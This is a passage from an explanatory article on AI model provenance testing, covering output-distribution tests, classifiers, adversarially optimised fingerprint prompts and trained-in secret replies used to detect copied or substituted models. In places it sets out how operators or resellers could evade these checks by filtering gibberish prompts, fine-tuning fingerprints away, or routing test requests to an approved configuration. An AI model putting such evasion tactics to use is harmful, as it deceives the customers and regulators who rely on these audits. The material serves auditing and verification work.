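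*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini forecast the outcomes of 568 yes-or-no questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests overlapping training data, similar post-training and similar architecture as causes. The correlations are weaker evidence of these similarities than they appear, because each model's error on a question is its forecast minus the same outcome. Three forecasters who said 50% every time would have perfectly correlated errors even if they shared no beliefs about the world.

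Unrelated models agreed on 42% to 60% of their mistakes in one study and 2% in another. Most of the difference probably comes from the number of wrong answers available, which is three on a four-option question and dozens for a founding year.

A strict matching rule may also have lowered Li's figure. Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini and Phi-4 had 181 questions that both got wrong, and none of their wrong answers counted as a match. If a pair matched 2% of the time, the chance of that result would be less than 3%. Many of the questions ask for a year or a country, so even two models guessing blindly should sometimes give the same wrong answer.

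The two findings are therefore compatible, but the multiple-choice results still matter for Li's test. On the ten-option leaderboard, models agreed on wrong answers about three times as often as they would by choosing at random. If models favour the same wrong years to a similar degree, a rate of 2% would become 6% or 7%. At that rate, finding a pair like GPT-5 and Grok-4 among 14,000 pairs would not be very surprising.

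### Sharing data without sharing weights

*TokenPrint* directly examines how alike two models become when their developers train them separately on the same data. Wu and colleagues gave 32 open-weight models 250 incomplete sentences, such as "The capital of Burkina Faso is", and recorded the 20 tokens each model ranked highest near its final layer.

Two models can share tokens for reasons unrelated to the question, particularly if they use the same vocabulary. The excess scores below correct for this by subtracting the overlap between one model's list for each prompt and the other's list for a different prompt.

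| Relationship | Pairs | Raw score | Excess score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same training data, no shared weights | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuned from a documented base | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Next generation from the same developer | 30 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| No documented relationship | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Models that shared only their data scored at least as high as models that shared weights. The top row contains only three pairs, all from the Pythia family, which a single group trained with one recipe. But the researchers found the same effect in models that other projects had trained on the same dataset, the Pile. One of those projects used a different tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens), and another used a different kind of network. Comparing the models' final outputs gave these pairs excess scores of 0.35 to 0.43, compared with 0.15 for pairs with no documented relationship.

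Many of the prompts are easy, and the score counts every likely token, including those that never appear in an answer, so this is not a test of rare facts. After less than 1% of the training run, two Pythia models already had an excess score of 0.25, although a correct answer appeared among the top 20 tokens for only 2% of the factual prompts. Much of the similarity must therefore come from something other than stored facts. Still, the result undermines any inference that one model descends from another because they behave alike, unless the tester knows how alike they would be if they had merely learned from the same text.

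*TokenPrint* did better at narrowing down a list of candidates. For each of five R1 distillations, Wu and colleagues ranked 33 candidate parents by similarity. The true parent came first once and second four times, usually behind a close relative, such as a chat version of the same model. When they removed the true parent from the list, a model from the same developer came first in all five cases. A tester who doesn't know whether the true parent is among the candidates therefore can't assume that the nearest match is the parent.

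### How to make the test more reliable

A tester could replace the single 2% rate with a separate rate for each question. The tester would put the questions to a panel of models unrelated to the two under investigation and record how often each wrong answer appears. If 40 panel models get a museum's date wrong, and 20 of them give 1900 but only one gives 1913, a match on 1913 is good evidence that the two models are related, while a match on 1900 is almost no evidence.

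Suppose Heron and Wren both get 20 questions wrong and match on five. If unrelated models match on each question 2% of the time, the chance of five or more matches is about 4 in 100,000. Now suppose the panel shows that four of the questions have a popular wrong answer, and unrelated models match on each of those half the time. With the rate still 2% for the other 16, the chance of five or more matches rises to about 3%. Five matches are then no longer very strong evidence, because a search through a few dozen pairs of unrelated models would probably produce that result by accident.

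The panel should resemble Heron and Wren in both ability and how often they guess, since cautious models make different mistakes. The tester should also leave out models that may have been trained on Heron's outputs. Otherwise Heron's mistakes would look common, and the tester could miss a real link.

A high score found by searching many pairs needs confirmation on new questions. The top pair out of 14,000 ranks first partly through luck, which won't carry over to those questions. If a first round picks out the 50 most suspicious pairs, the second round has to correct for only 50 comparisons, so a p-value below 0.001 would be convincing even after the correction.

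The second round should also be much larger. Suppose that, among questions both models get wrong, unrelated models match on 2% and a descendant matches its ancestor on 10%. With 20 such questions and a cut-off of three matches, a tester will wrongly flag fewer than 1% of unrelated pairs but find only about a third of descendants. With 100 questions and a cut-off of six, the tester will wrongly flag about 1.5% of unrelated pairs and find 94% of descendants. Asking the models for a best guess, so that they don't decline to answer, is probably the easiest way to get that many questions both get wrong.

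Finally, the tester should run Heron repeatedly to find out how often its wrong answers match from one run to the next. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, which Li believes share weights, gave the same wrong answer on only 56% of the questions both got wrong. If two runs of Heron match on 60%, then a score of 0.30 between Heron and Wren is half of what an identical model would score, and looks much more suspicious than 0.30 out of 1. Repeated runs would also show which wrong answers are stable, and the tester could give those more weight.

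### A test that doesn't depend on control models

Even a carefully chosen panel is only a guess about what an unrelated model would do. The training-order test by Kuditipudi and colleagues, which checks whether a suspected descendant remembers later training examples slightly better than earlier ones, avoids that guess.

To run the test, Alder takes a random sample of Heron's training examples and notes the position of each in the training run. It then finds the probability Wren assigns to the text of each example and calculates the rank correlation between probability and position. Suppose the correlation is slightly positive. Alder then shuffles the positions at random 999 times, recalculating the correlation each time. If Wren is independent of Heron's training run, the real order is equivalent to another random shuffle, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the highest of the 1,000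 correlations. If the real order gives the highest correlation, the p-value is 0.001.

The shuffling isn't needed in practice, because statisticians already know how a rank correlation behaves when two lists are unrelated, and a formula gives the p-value directly. A correlation of 0.01 across 10,000 examples could easily be luck (the p-value is about 0.16). Across a million examples, the same correlation is ten standard errors from zero and very unlikely to be luck.

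Some texts are easier to predict than others for any model, which adds noise. Kuditipudi and colleagues reduce this noise by subtracting the log-probabilities that an independent reference model gives to the same examples. If Wren's API returns text without probabilities, Alder can estimate them from the tokens Wren produces, but this takes many more queries.

This test has an exact null model, which none of the repairs to the rare-fact test can provide. Popular mistakes, similar ability and shared data can't distort the result, because none of them depends on how Alder happened to shuffle its examples. *TokenPrint*'s similarity score, by contrast, was almost the same for models that had seen their data in the same order (0.463) and in different orders (0.462), so it can't distinguish shared training data from a shared training run.

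The guarantee holds only if Alder shuffled its training data. If it trained on simple texts first and difficult ones later, an independent model's probabilities could also correlate with that order, because simple texts tend to be easier to predict. Developers often train in several phases with different data, so Alder would have to apply the test within one shuffled phase. It would also have to show a sceptical outsider that the recorded order is genuine, since someone who invented the order after seeing Wren's probabilities could produce any correlation they wanted.

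Kuditipudi and colleagues adapted the method for cases where Alder has only text that Wren may have written. In one version, Alder divides its training data into consecutive blocks and checks whether the text shares more phrases with the later ones. This needs several hundred thousand tokens to work well. In the other, Alder starts from a copy of Heron saved near the end of training and repeats the rest of the run several times, reshuffling the data each time. It then checks whether the original Heron assigns the text a higher probability than these copies do. A few hundred tokens can be enough, but Alder has to pay for the extra training. The researchers report only approximate p-values for this version, because exact ones would require retraining many more copies.

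## Comparing the distributions of models' outputs

In a rare-fact test, the tester usually asks each question once. If two answers, such as 1913 and 1921, are almost equally likely, further training can change which one the model gives, and the test then records a mismatch. Sampling the answer hundreds of times would show that the two years are still about equally common, and tests of output distributions use this extra information. These tests also don't need obscure questions, because models differ even in how they answer trivial ones.

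### From replies to a distance

The tester sends each of several prompts many times to the suspect model and to a trusted reference, with random sampling on so that the replies vary. The tester then counts how often each reply occurs to estimate each model's distribution, calculates the distance between the two distributions for each prompt, averages the distances and compares the result with a threshold. To set the threshold, the tester needs to know how far apart two batches of replies usually are when they come from the same model and when they come from different models.

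For short answers, a convenient distance is the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). If P and Q are the two distributions and M is their average, then

JSD = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

where each sum runs over all the possible answers. Suppose Heron and Wren each name a random number 30 times. Heron says 42 eighteen times, 37 nine times and 73 three times. Wren says them six, nine and fifteen times.

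| Answer | Heron (P) | Wren (Q) | Average (M) | P log₂(P/M) | Q log₂(Q/M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.35 | −0.20 |
| 37 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| 73 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.16 | 0.37 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The JSD is the average of the last two sums, or 0.18. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. If someone tosses a coin to choose between Heron and Wren and reports only the number the chosen model gave, that number carries an average of 0.18 bits of information about which model it was.

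Two batches of replies from the same model would differ somewhat by chance. With 30 replies in each batch and three possible answers, their JSD would average about 0.02 and reach 0.18 less than once in a thousand tries. So Heron and Wren really do differ on this prompt. But they could still be the same model, because a change of software or settings can also shift a distribution.

### What one-word answers reveal

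Bruckner ran the largest test of this kind, using ten tasks such as naming a random number, a favourite colour or a random city, or flipping a coin. Each task came in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, for 40 prompts in total. Bruckner sent them to 165 models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, usually 30 times per prompt at temperature 1. At that temperature, a model picks each token with the probability it computed for that token.

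The models' answers were far from random. On a typical prompt, a model gave its most common answer 71% of the time. When asked in English for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max returned 42 all 30 times, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly returned 47, and Llama 3.3 mostly returned 53. GPT-4o returned a mix of 42, 37 and 57.

To measure accuracy, Bruckner split each model's replies into two halves and calculated the average JSD between them, then did the same for halves from different models. The median was 0.140 for the same model and 0.463 for different models. The equal error rate, measured at the threshold where the test rejects genuine models as often as it accepts impostors, was 7.3% with all 40 prompts, 10.6% with eight and 23.3% with one.

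The survey took about 326,000 replies and cost $34.44, or 21 cents per model. An audit that collects 15 replies to each of eight prompts needs 120 queries.

An error rate of 7.3% is good for such a cheap test, but high if the result will be used to accuse someone. If 50 of 1,000 endpoints serve the wrong model, the test will catch about 46 of them and wrongly flag about 69 of the others. The substituted models in Bruckner's test were also easy to detect, because fewer than a tenth of the comparisons were between models from the same family. A dishonest reseller might well substitute a smaller model from the same family as the one advertised.

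Comparing each model with itself was also easy, since both halves of its outputs came from the same mix of providers over the same period. For 31 models, Bruckner could compare copies from different providers, and the median distance rose to 0.227. Even the copies of GPT-4 from Microsoft's Azure and OpenAI were 0.392 apart. Ten of the 34 pairs of providers were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Some of those providers may have been serving something other than the advertised model, but Bruckner notes that updated weights or openly disclosed quantization could also explain the differences. A tester should therefore take the reference from the same provider where possible, or allow for a wider range of distances.

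Bruckner also left out models that always reason before answering, because their replies come from a different process than a direct one-word answer. This exclusion now covers some of the models that customers most want to check.

### Identity is easier to detect than descent

If these habits pass from parent to descendant, related models should be close together. Bruckner found that 59.5% of models had a nearest neighbour from the same documented family, compared with 18.4% expected by chance. The rate was highest for GLM and Mistral models and lower for Gemini models, at 55%.

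Sorting all the models into groups worked much less well. Bruckner clustered the models by distance into 19 groups, to match the number of family labels. The match between groups and labels scored 0.023, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Part of the reason is that one label, "other", covered 17 models from unrelated companies. Families also don't form compact clusters, because a model often has one close relative nearby while the rest of its family is scattered.

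Three cases show how well distance can be used to infer descent. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was 0.141 from an open-weight Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. Bruckner would expect that distance between two batches of replies from one model, so the two are probably the same model or nearly the same. Cogito v2.1, whose developer trained it from a DeepSeek V3 base, was closest to three DeepSeek models, at distances of 0.268 to 0.308. These distances fit its documented descent but are too large to show that it is the same model as any of them. Nvidia's Nemotron Super 49B v1.5 descends from Llama 3.3, yet it was closer to Qwen models (0.303) than to any Llama model.

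Cogito and Nemotron were both about 0.3 from their nearest neighbours, but a tester who knew only the distances would have traced Cogito correctly and Nemotron wrongly. A very small distance is good evidence of identity, a moderate one justifies further testing, and a large one does not rule out descent. Even when the family is identified correctly, its models may not share weights. Labels such as GPT and Gemini cover a company's successive models, which may resemble each other because the company reused its data and post-training methods.

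### Testing whether two sets of replies come from the same model

Counting works for one-word answers but fails for paragraphs, because a model rarely writes the same paragraph twice. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) instead measure how similar the replies are. For each pair of replies, they count the positions where both have the same token or character. They then compare the average similarity within each model's replies with the average between the two models' replies.

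Suppose two of Heron's replies to a prompt agree at 24% of positions on average, two replies from an endpoint that claims to serve Heron agree at 28%, and a reply from Heron and one from the endpoint agree at 18%. The distance, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is 0.24 + 0.28 − 2 × 0.18 = 0.16. If the endpoint were serving Heron with the same settings, all three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero.

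To check whether a distance of 0.16 could be due to chance, the tester can pool the replies to each prompt, split them at random into two groups and recalculate the distance, repeating this many times. If only 1% of the random splits give a distance at least as large as the original, the p-value is about 0.01. This is a two-sample test, and its null hypothesis is that both sets of replies come from the same distribution.

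With 25 prompts, ten replies to each and a cut-off of 0.05, the test detected quantized or watermarked versions of a model 77.4% of the time in the median case. It almost always detected a switch to a completely different model. Switches within the Llama family were harder to detect when the test compared characters instead of tokens, as it must for models that split text differently. It then distinguished Llama 3.1 8B from the 70B version 75% of the time.

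In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 Llama endpoints run by nine companies. Each audit cost less than a dollar. They flagged the 11 endpoints whose replies differed from those of Meta's published weights at both full and 16-bit precision. The replies from one company's version of Llama 3 8B differed from those of the published weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did.

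These results don't prove that any company substituted another model. Quantization, a watermark or a mistake in the sampling software would also change the distribution. The 2025 paper *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* found that the test detected quantization of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually only about 5% of the time, which is the rate expected by chance at the usual cut-off. It also found large distances between copies of the same model, even when a reputable provider served one of them.

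A descendant's output distribution is not expected to equal its parent's, so rejecting equality is no evidence against descent. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples of computer code. After one pass through them, the test distinguished the new model from the original more than half the time, even though the prompts were extracts from Wikipedia. The distance between two models' distributions can still be informative, because it was usually smaller for models from one family than for models of the same size from different families.

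### Training a classifier to recognise models

The tests described so far compare a suspect with one named model. A tester without a particular model in mind can train a classifier to choose from a list of known models. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) does this with eight prompts, including questions about who created the model, requests it should refuse and sentences that mix several languages. The method is meant for security testing, because an attacker who knows which model an application uses can tailor the attack to it.

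The name a model gives for itself is unreliable evidence of its identity. SOLAR-10.7B gave its name as GPT-3, and one of the small Phi-3 models gave its name as GPT-4, probably because their training data included text from OpenAI's models. But a classifier can still use these wrong answers, because they are consistent enough to help identify the model.

An application may add its own instructions, change the temperature or insert documents into the prompt. Pasquini and colleagues therefore trained the classifier on replies collected under many such configurations, and tested it on configurations not used in training. It identified the correct model version out of 42 in 95.3% of cases with all eight prompts, and in about 90% with three.

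A second version turns each model's replies into a list of numbers, called a signature, and looks for the nearest signature in a database. It was 91% accurate for models included in its training and 81% accurate for models whose signatures the researchers added afterwards. The 81% figure is more realistic for new releases.

The classifier did worst on Llama 3 70B, which it confused with Smaug, a fine-tuned version of it. This is an error if the aim is to name the exact version, but it would be useful for detecting descent, so LLMmap's insensitivity to small changes might seem to make it a good lineage test.

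*Beyond QA Matching* (Zeng, Chen and Wu, 2026) tested several methods on 22 models with documented parents. Each method ranked up to 19 candidate parents per model. LLMmap ranked the true parent first for only 5 models, and Gao and colleagues' distance did so for 14. Siblings and other close relatives among the candidates were only part of the difficulty. LLMmap scored the true parent as closer than a model from a different family in only 70% of comparisons, and Gao and colleagues' distance did so in 78%.

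Zeng and colleagues' own method ranked the true parent first in all 22 cases. They ask two models 971 multiple-choice questions and make 13 small edits to each question, such as changing the formatting or rewording a phrase. They record how each edit changes the probabilities of the four options, pick the 25 questions where the edits change both models' probabilities most, and check whether those probabilities move in the same directions. Comparing the probabilities on the unedited questions ranked the parent above an unrelated model in 97% of comparisons, nearly as often as their method did, but ranked the true parent first in only 19 cases.

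So a method can separate families almost perfectly and still pick a sibling as the parent. The perfect score also came from a test where the true parent was always on the list, and the method needs the probabilities of all four options, which many APIs don't provide. *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (2026) also uses token probabilities, arguing that sampled text varies too much between queries. It tests whether a suspect is closer to the source model than reference models are, so the result again depends on the choice of references.

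### Choosing prompts that survive further training

All these methods use prompts that suit any model. An owner with the weights can instead search for prompts that make their model behave unusually and should have the same effect on its descendants.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe a method called LLMPrint in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*. They pick two words at random, such as "lamp" and "river", and ask the model to output a random word from its vocabulary. They follow this request with a string of tokens, which a program adjusts one at a time until the model is much more likely to begin its reply with one of the two words than with anything else, and slightly more likely to begin with "lamp" than with "river".

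When a model prefers one word to another by only a small margin, the preference is distinctive because another model could easily have the opposite one. But further training may also reverse it, as with the choice between 1913 and 1921. LLMPrint therefore uses about 300 pairs of words, so that a descendant can still be identified if it keeps more of the preferences than an unrelated model would match by chance.

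The tester bases the threshold on how often unrelated models agree with Heron. Suppose they agree on 52% of the pairs on average, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If the tester sets the threshold three standard deviations above the average, a suspect has to agree with Heron on at least 64% of the pairs to meet it.

Hu and colleagues tested LLMPrint on five base models and their descendants, of which 463 were post-trained and 230 quantized. Using only text replies, it identified 87% to 96% of the post-trained models and 81% to 98% of the quantized ones, depending on the base. It wrongly linked at most 1.5% of models descended from other bases. For Llama 3 8B, LLMmap identified 79% of post-trained descendants but only 33% of quantized ones, and it wrongly linked 56% of unrelated quantized models.

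The post-trained descendants that LLMPrint missed had often lost much of their general ability, so they were less valuable copies. But without access to probabilities, the method takes 30,000 queries, 100 for each of 300 preferences. Finding the prompts also took about 60 hours on one graphics processor. The prompts have to stay secret, because in tests an attacker who was given them and the word pairs could remove the fingerprint completely through further training.

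*RAFP* (Tsai, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses complete responses instead of preferences between two words. (The method was apparently called RoFL in an earlier version.) It starts with a prompt of very unlikely tokens, which looks like gibberish in several alphabets, and records the model's most probable response. A program then adjusts the prompt to make that response more probable in the original model and in a few fine-tuned versions of it.

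They use gibberish because fine-tuning mostly involves ordinary text. Each training example adjusts the weights to make its own response more likely. Examples that resemble the gibberish prompt could greatly change the probability of the model's original response to it, but there are hardly any. Ordinary examples are plentiful, but they should raise that probability about as often as they lower it, so their effects largely cancel out.

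Tsai and colleagues turn this into a bound on how much one training step can change the log-probability of the secret response. With probability at least 1 − δ, and ignoring a small term in η², the change is at most

ηL² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)√(2 ln(2/δ)/n)]

Here η is the learning rate, L is the largest possible gradient from one example (which limits how much that example can change the weights), ρ is the share of fine-tuning prompts that are as rare as the secret one, and n is the number of examples in the step. If ρ is 0.1%, n is 10,000 and δ is 0.05, the bracket is about 0.028. The change is then less than 3% of what it could be if every example had a gradient of size L in the same direction.

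The proof covers only one step of fine-tuning, which usually takes hundreds or thousands, and small changes in the same direction would add up. It also assumes that the effects of ordinary examples average out to about zero, which is most of what needs proving. The argument gives a plausible reason for the fingerprints to last, but the evidence that they do comes from the experiments.

In those experiments, the four original models gave the secret response to all ten of their prompts. After fine-tuning on five ordinary datasets, they gave it to an average of between 93% and 100% of the prompts. Results varied much more among nine public descendants of Llama 2 7B, which other developers had trained in their own ways. Two reproduced all the responses, but the medical model Meditron reproduced only 20%.

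None of five unrelated models reproduced any of the responses. Five models are too few to establish a low false positive rate, since zero out of five is compatible with a true rate as high as 45%. The true rate is probably far lower, because an unrelated model is unlikely to answer a particular string of gibberish with a particular response.

For the same reason, a match would be better evidence of copied weights than a similar distribution of random numbers would be. A student trained on Heron's ordinary replies would be unlikely to learn Heron's response to a prompt that isn't in the training data. Consistent with this, Tsai and colleagues list distillation among the changes that could erase the fingerprint, although they did not measure its effect.

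The operator of a suspect model can also block prompts that look like gibberish. A simple filter for improbable text rejected all the original prompts. When the researchers searched for more natural-looking prompts, the filter rejected only 20% of them, but the share of responses that survived fine-tuning fell from 100% to 80%.

LLMPrint and RAFP compare only a few features of the output distribution that should survive further training. A quantized copy of Heron should pass both tests but fail an equality test that uses enough samples. The two methods suit an owner who suspects that someone has taken a model's weights, but a customer with only API access to Heron can't use them because finding the prompts requires the weights.

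### How the earlier conversation changes the result

Testers usually collect their reference replies in new conversations. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, shows that these replies can mislead them, because a model that takes over another model's conversation picks up the first model's style.

A reseller could save money by switching to a cheaper model partway through a conversation. An API customer's software resends the whole conversation with every message, so the later turns cost the most. In Tian's eight-turn conversations, a reseller who served the advertised model for the first four turns and a cheaper one for the rest would save 52% to 61% of the bill.

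Tian trained a classifier to recognise models from their text and set it so that it wrongly flagged about 5% of replies from the advertised model. The table shows how often it correctly flagged replies from a different model.

| Advertised model | Substitute | In the substitute's own conversation | After taking over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 97% | 72% |
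| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | MiniMax M3 | 97% | 55% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | 97% | 94% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98% | 92% |

Training the classifier on conversations with a switch helped it recognise DeepSeek but made no difference for MiniMax, which was not in the training data.

Tian then changed the earlier turns to find the cause. Much of the effect disappeared when another model paraphrased them. When a third model rewrote them in its own style, the substitute's replies moved towards that third model. The substitute was therefore imitating the style of the conversation. It was not copying phrases, since hardly any of DeepSeek's eight-word sequences came from the earlier turns.

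Asking for random numbers avoids this problem, and it detected every substitute even after a switch. But a long conversation also changes the genuine model's answers. When asked for a random digit, Gemma 3 27B answered 3 in 94% of cases in new conversations and 7 in 77% of cases in long ones. A tester who used new conversations as the reference would have flagged the genuine Gemma every time and the genuine Claude Sonnet 28% of the time. With the same kind of reference, Gao and colleagues' test rejected the genuine model in at least 55% of trials for each of the nine models.

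Rare facts held up better. Tian tried a reduced version of the test by Fang and colleagues, which asks for obscure numbers and allows for changes in the official model's own answers. It flagged 3% of genuine sessions and 97% of substitutes after a switch. Tian tested only two models, and a third recalled too few facts consistently to be included. Still, a conversation about cooking would plausibly affect the digit a model picks most often more than its recall of a museum's founding date.

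Tian's solution, Lineup, gives the reference model the same conversation. At each turn to be checked, the tester sends the full history to the official API four times. A classifier then ranks the four genuine replies and the reseller's reply by how much each resembles the advertised model's output. If the reseller is honest, all five replies come from the same model given the same history, so the reseller's has a one in five chance of ranking last.

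A single last place is weak evidence, but an honest reseller would come last four times in a row in only one of 625 conversations. Lineup can also fail a reseller that doesn't come last every time. It converts each rank into a p-value, with last place becoming a random number between 0 and 0.2, and adds up −2 ln *p* across the turns. Over four turns, an honest reseller's total exceeds 15.5 only 5% of the time. Four last places with p-values of 0.1 give a total of 18.4, so this reseller would fail.

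This design doesn't require control models or an assumption about how similar unrelated models are. A poor classifier weakens the test but doesn't cause extra false alarms. On Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, Lineup flagged 5.6% of 160 honest sessions, close to the intended 5%. It caught 81% of 240 sessions that used a substitute model after checking four turns. The 16 reference replies cost about $0.45 for Sonnet.

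The same-history reference matters more than the ranking. A classifier with a fixed threshold caught 77% of the same substitutes when Tian set the threshold using honest sessions from the same period, which a tester would rarely have. When Tian collected the reference replies two to four days late, Lineup rejected 3 of 24 honest Sonnet sessions. A reseller who knew the classifier could generate eight replies and send the one that looked most genuine. In a test on open models, this cut detection from 90% to 78%.

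### When the settings are what matters

Most provenance tests treat changes of temperature, instructions or precision as noise, but a regulator may care about these changes. If an inspector has approved Heron with one set of safety instructions, the same weights could behave quite differently with another. In *FLIPS*, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) therefore try to identify a model together with its settings.

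FLIPS prompts the model for a random sequence of two symbols, such as 0110100. It calculates 57 statistics for each sequence, many of them from a standard set of tests for random number generators, and a classifier uses them to match the sequence to a known configuration. The sequences are far from random. In a separate analysis of the models' probabilities, one symbol was usually more than twice as likely as the other. The next symbol was therefore mostly determined before any random sampling, and the model's settings affected which symbol was more likely.

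FLIPS was tested on 237 configurations of 25 open models, which varied in temperature, instructions and quantization and included some versions with refusal behaviour removed. Using 32 sequences, it identified the exact configuration 77% of the time, compared with at most 33% for a version of LLMmap retrained for the task. FLIPS rarely mistook one model for another, and most of its errors were between configurations of the same model with different instructions or levels of quantization.

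It was much worse at noticing a configuration it had never seen. When the researchers left 10% of the configurations out of its training, it flagged 41% of their replies as new, and only 23% of its flags were correct. A regulator could use it to check that a service still matches an approved configuration, but could not rely on it to spot an unfamiliar one. The method also assumes the provider is honest, since a provider who recognised a test request could send it to the approved configuration.

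## Embedding a fingerprint or watermark

LLMPrint and RAFP search for prompts to which a model already responds in an unusual way. An owner who can still change the model before release can instead train unusual responses into it. Alder could teach Heron some secret replies, which would be stored in its weights, so any model that later gave them would probably descend from Heron. Alder could also have its software mark the text that Heron writes. Because this mark is carried in the text, it would help show that Heron wrote a passage, not that another model descends from Heron.

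### Training in secret replies

The owner embeds a fingerprint by fine-tuning the model on secret prompts and replies. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), an early version for chat-style models, used ten prompts. Each was a jumble of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and arbitrary tokens, followed by the word "FINGERPRINT". The reply to all ten was the Japanese word for hedgehog. The training set also contained five ordinary examples for each secret one, to keep the model behaving normally. Fingerprinting a 13-billion-parameter Llama model took less than a minute on one graphics processor.

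As with RAFP, the operator of a stolen copy can block such gibberish, and may disable the fingerprint by accident. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2026) embedded this kind of fingerprint in Llama 3 8B in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*. When they added an instruction to answer courteously, the probability of the secret reply fell below 4%.

Ordinary English prompts would get past the filter, but if the owner pairs each one with a random word, the model has to learn nonsensical continuations of normal sentences, which damages it. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase et al., 2025) reports that quality dropped significantly beyond 256 such pairs.

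### Replies that are unlikely but plausible

Nasery and colleagues avoid most of the damage by choosing replies that the model could plausibly have produced anyway. They pick a common English word, ask a Llama model to write a sentence starting with it, and use 16 tokens of the result as the prompt. They then rank the possible next tokens by probability, skip the most likely ones until the skipped tokens' total probability reaches 80%, and choose the secret reply at random from the next three.

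Suppose the prompt is "The museum opened its doors in the", and Heron gives "spring" a probability of 45%, "summer" 25%, "early" 12%, "late" 6%, "autumn" 4% and "heart" 3%. The first three add up to 82%, so Alder sets them aside and picks one of "late", "autumn" and "heart". If it picks "heart", it trains Heron to continue the prompt with that word. Anyone reading the output would see a normal sentence about the museum's location.

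The original model gave the chosen tokens an average probability of 1.4%. At temperature 0 it would never produce them, because its most probable token is always excluded from the choice.

To limit the damage during training, the researchers also moved the weights three-quarters of the way back to their original values after each step and used ordinary text from the original model for a quarter of the training data. The table shows the effect of both measures on Llama 3.1 8B with 1,024 pairs. The quality score averages six benchmarks, and the last column gives the share of pairs that survived fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of general instructions.

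| Secret reply | Damage limited in training | Quality score | Pairs that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random token | No | 43.5 | 40% |
| Random token | Yes | 55.8 | 9% |
| Unlikely but plausible | No | 58.0 | 97% |
| Unlikely but plausible | Yes | 61.1 | 77% |

Choosing plausible secret replies improved both the model's quality and the share of those replies that survived. The measures that limit damage improved quality further, but they lowered the probability the model gave to the secret replies, so it lost more of them.

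With this method, Nasery and colleagues embedded 24,576 pairs in the same model without a significant drop in quality. The limit on the number of pairs is how much the training disturbs the model's other behaviour, not the model's storage capacity. Specifying one of these replies takes about 7 bits, so the whole set needs fewer than 200,000 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model can store 2 bits per parameter, which is about 16 billion bits for an 8-billion-parameter model.

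As the owner adds more pairs, a smaller share survives fine-tuning, but the number that survive still rises. About 790 of 1,024 pairs survived the Alpaca fine-tuning, compared with more than 4,900 of 8,192. When the researchers averaged the fingerprinted weights equally with those of Llama's instruction-tuned version, a common way to combine two models, 61% of 1,024 pairs survived.

Other groups got much worse results. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, embedded up to 1,024 of these pairs in three small models and fine-tuned each model in six ways. Afterwards, they could reliably detect the fingerprint in only one of the 18 cases. They started from instruction-tuned models, whereas Nasery and colleagues mainly used a base model, which may explain part of the difference.

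System prompts, the standing instructions an operator adds to every conversation, can also reduce fingerprint matches. Russinovich and colleagues found that a system prompt telling the model to talk like a pirate reduced matches from 100% to below 10%. Nasery and colleagues saw a smaller drop, from 99% to 55%, and restored the rate to 98.5% by including various system prompts in the fingerprint training. When Russinovich and colleagues switched on a similar option in the published code, matches rose to about 90%, but the model followed system prompts less reliably in normal use.

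### How many matches are enough

Suppose an unrelated model has a probability *q* of matching each secret reply. The chance that it matches at least *k* out of *n* is

P = Σ C(n, i) qⁱ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where the sum runs from *i* = *k* to *n*, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* prompts out of *n*.

With Nasery and colleagues' method, *q* can't exceed one in three. Alder picked each reply at random from three candidates and kept the choice secret, so a model with no connection to Heron can't do better than guess among them, whatever its developer trained it on. As with Alder's shuffled training order, the owner's random choices provide the null model, so the tester needs no control models. In practice *q* is lower. Most of the unrelated models the researchers checked gave most of the secret replies a probability below 10%. For the fingerprints of Russinovich and colleagues, the probability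 was below one in 1,000.

| Matches out of 10 | q = 1/3 | q = 1/10 | q = 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 90% | 26% | 0.0045% |
| 5 or more | 21% | 0.16% | less than 1 in a trillion |
| 8 or more | 0.34% | less than 1 in a million | practically zero |

Two matches out of ten can therefore be very strong evidence or none at all, depending on how the owner chose the replies.

With more prompts, Alder can keep both kinds of error low. Suppose a descendant of Heron still gives 77% of the secret replies. If Alder sends ten prompts and requires eight matches, it wrongly flags at most 0.34% of unrelated models, but it catches only 59% of such descendants. If it sends 100 prompts and requires 60 matches, it wrongly flags at most about 4 unrelated models in 100 million and catches practically every such descendant.

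A cautious threshold can miss descendants, though. If Alder sends 1,024 prompts and assumes that unrelated models match a third of the time, it expects 341 matches by chance and might set the threshold at about 390. A descendant that had kept 30% of the replies would match only about 307 times and pass as unrelated, even though unrelated models would probably match fewer than 100 times in practice.

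### Why an owner might want thousands of pairs

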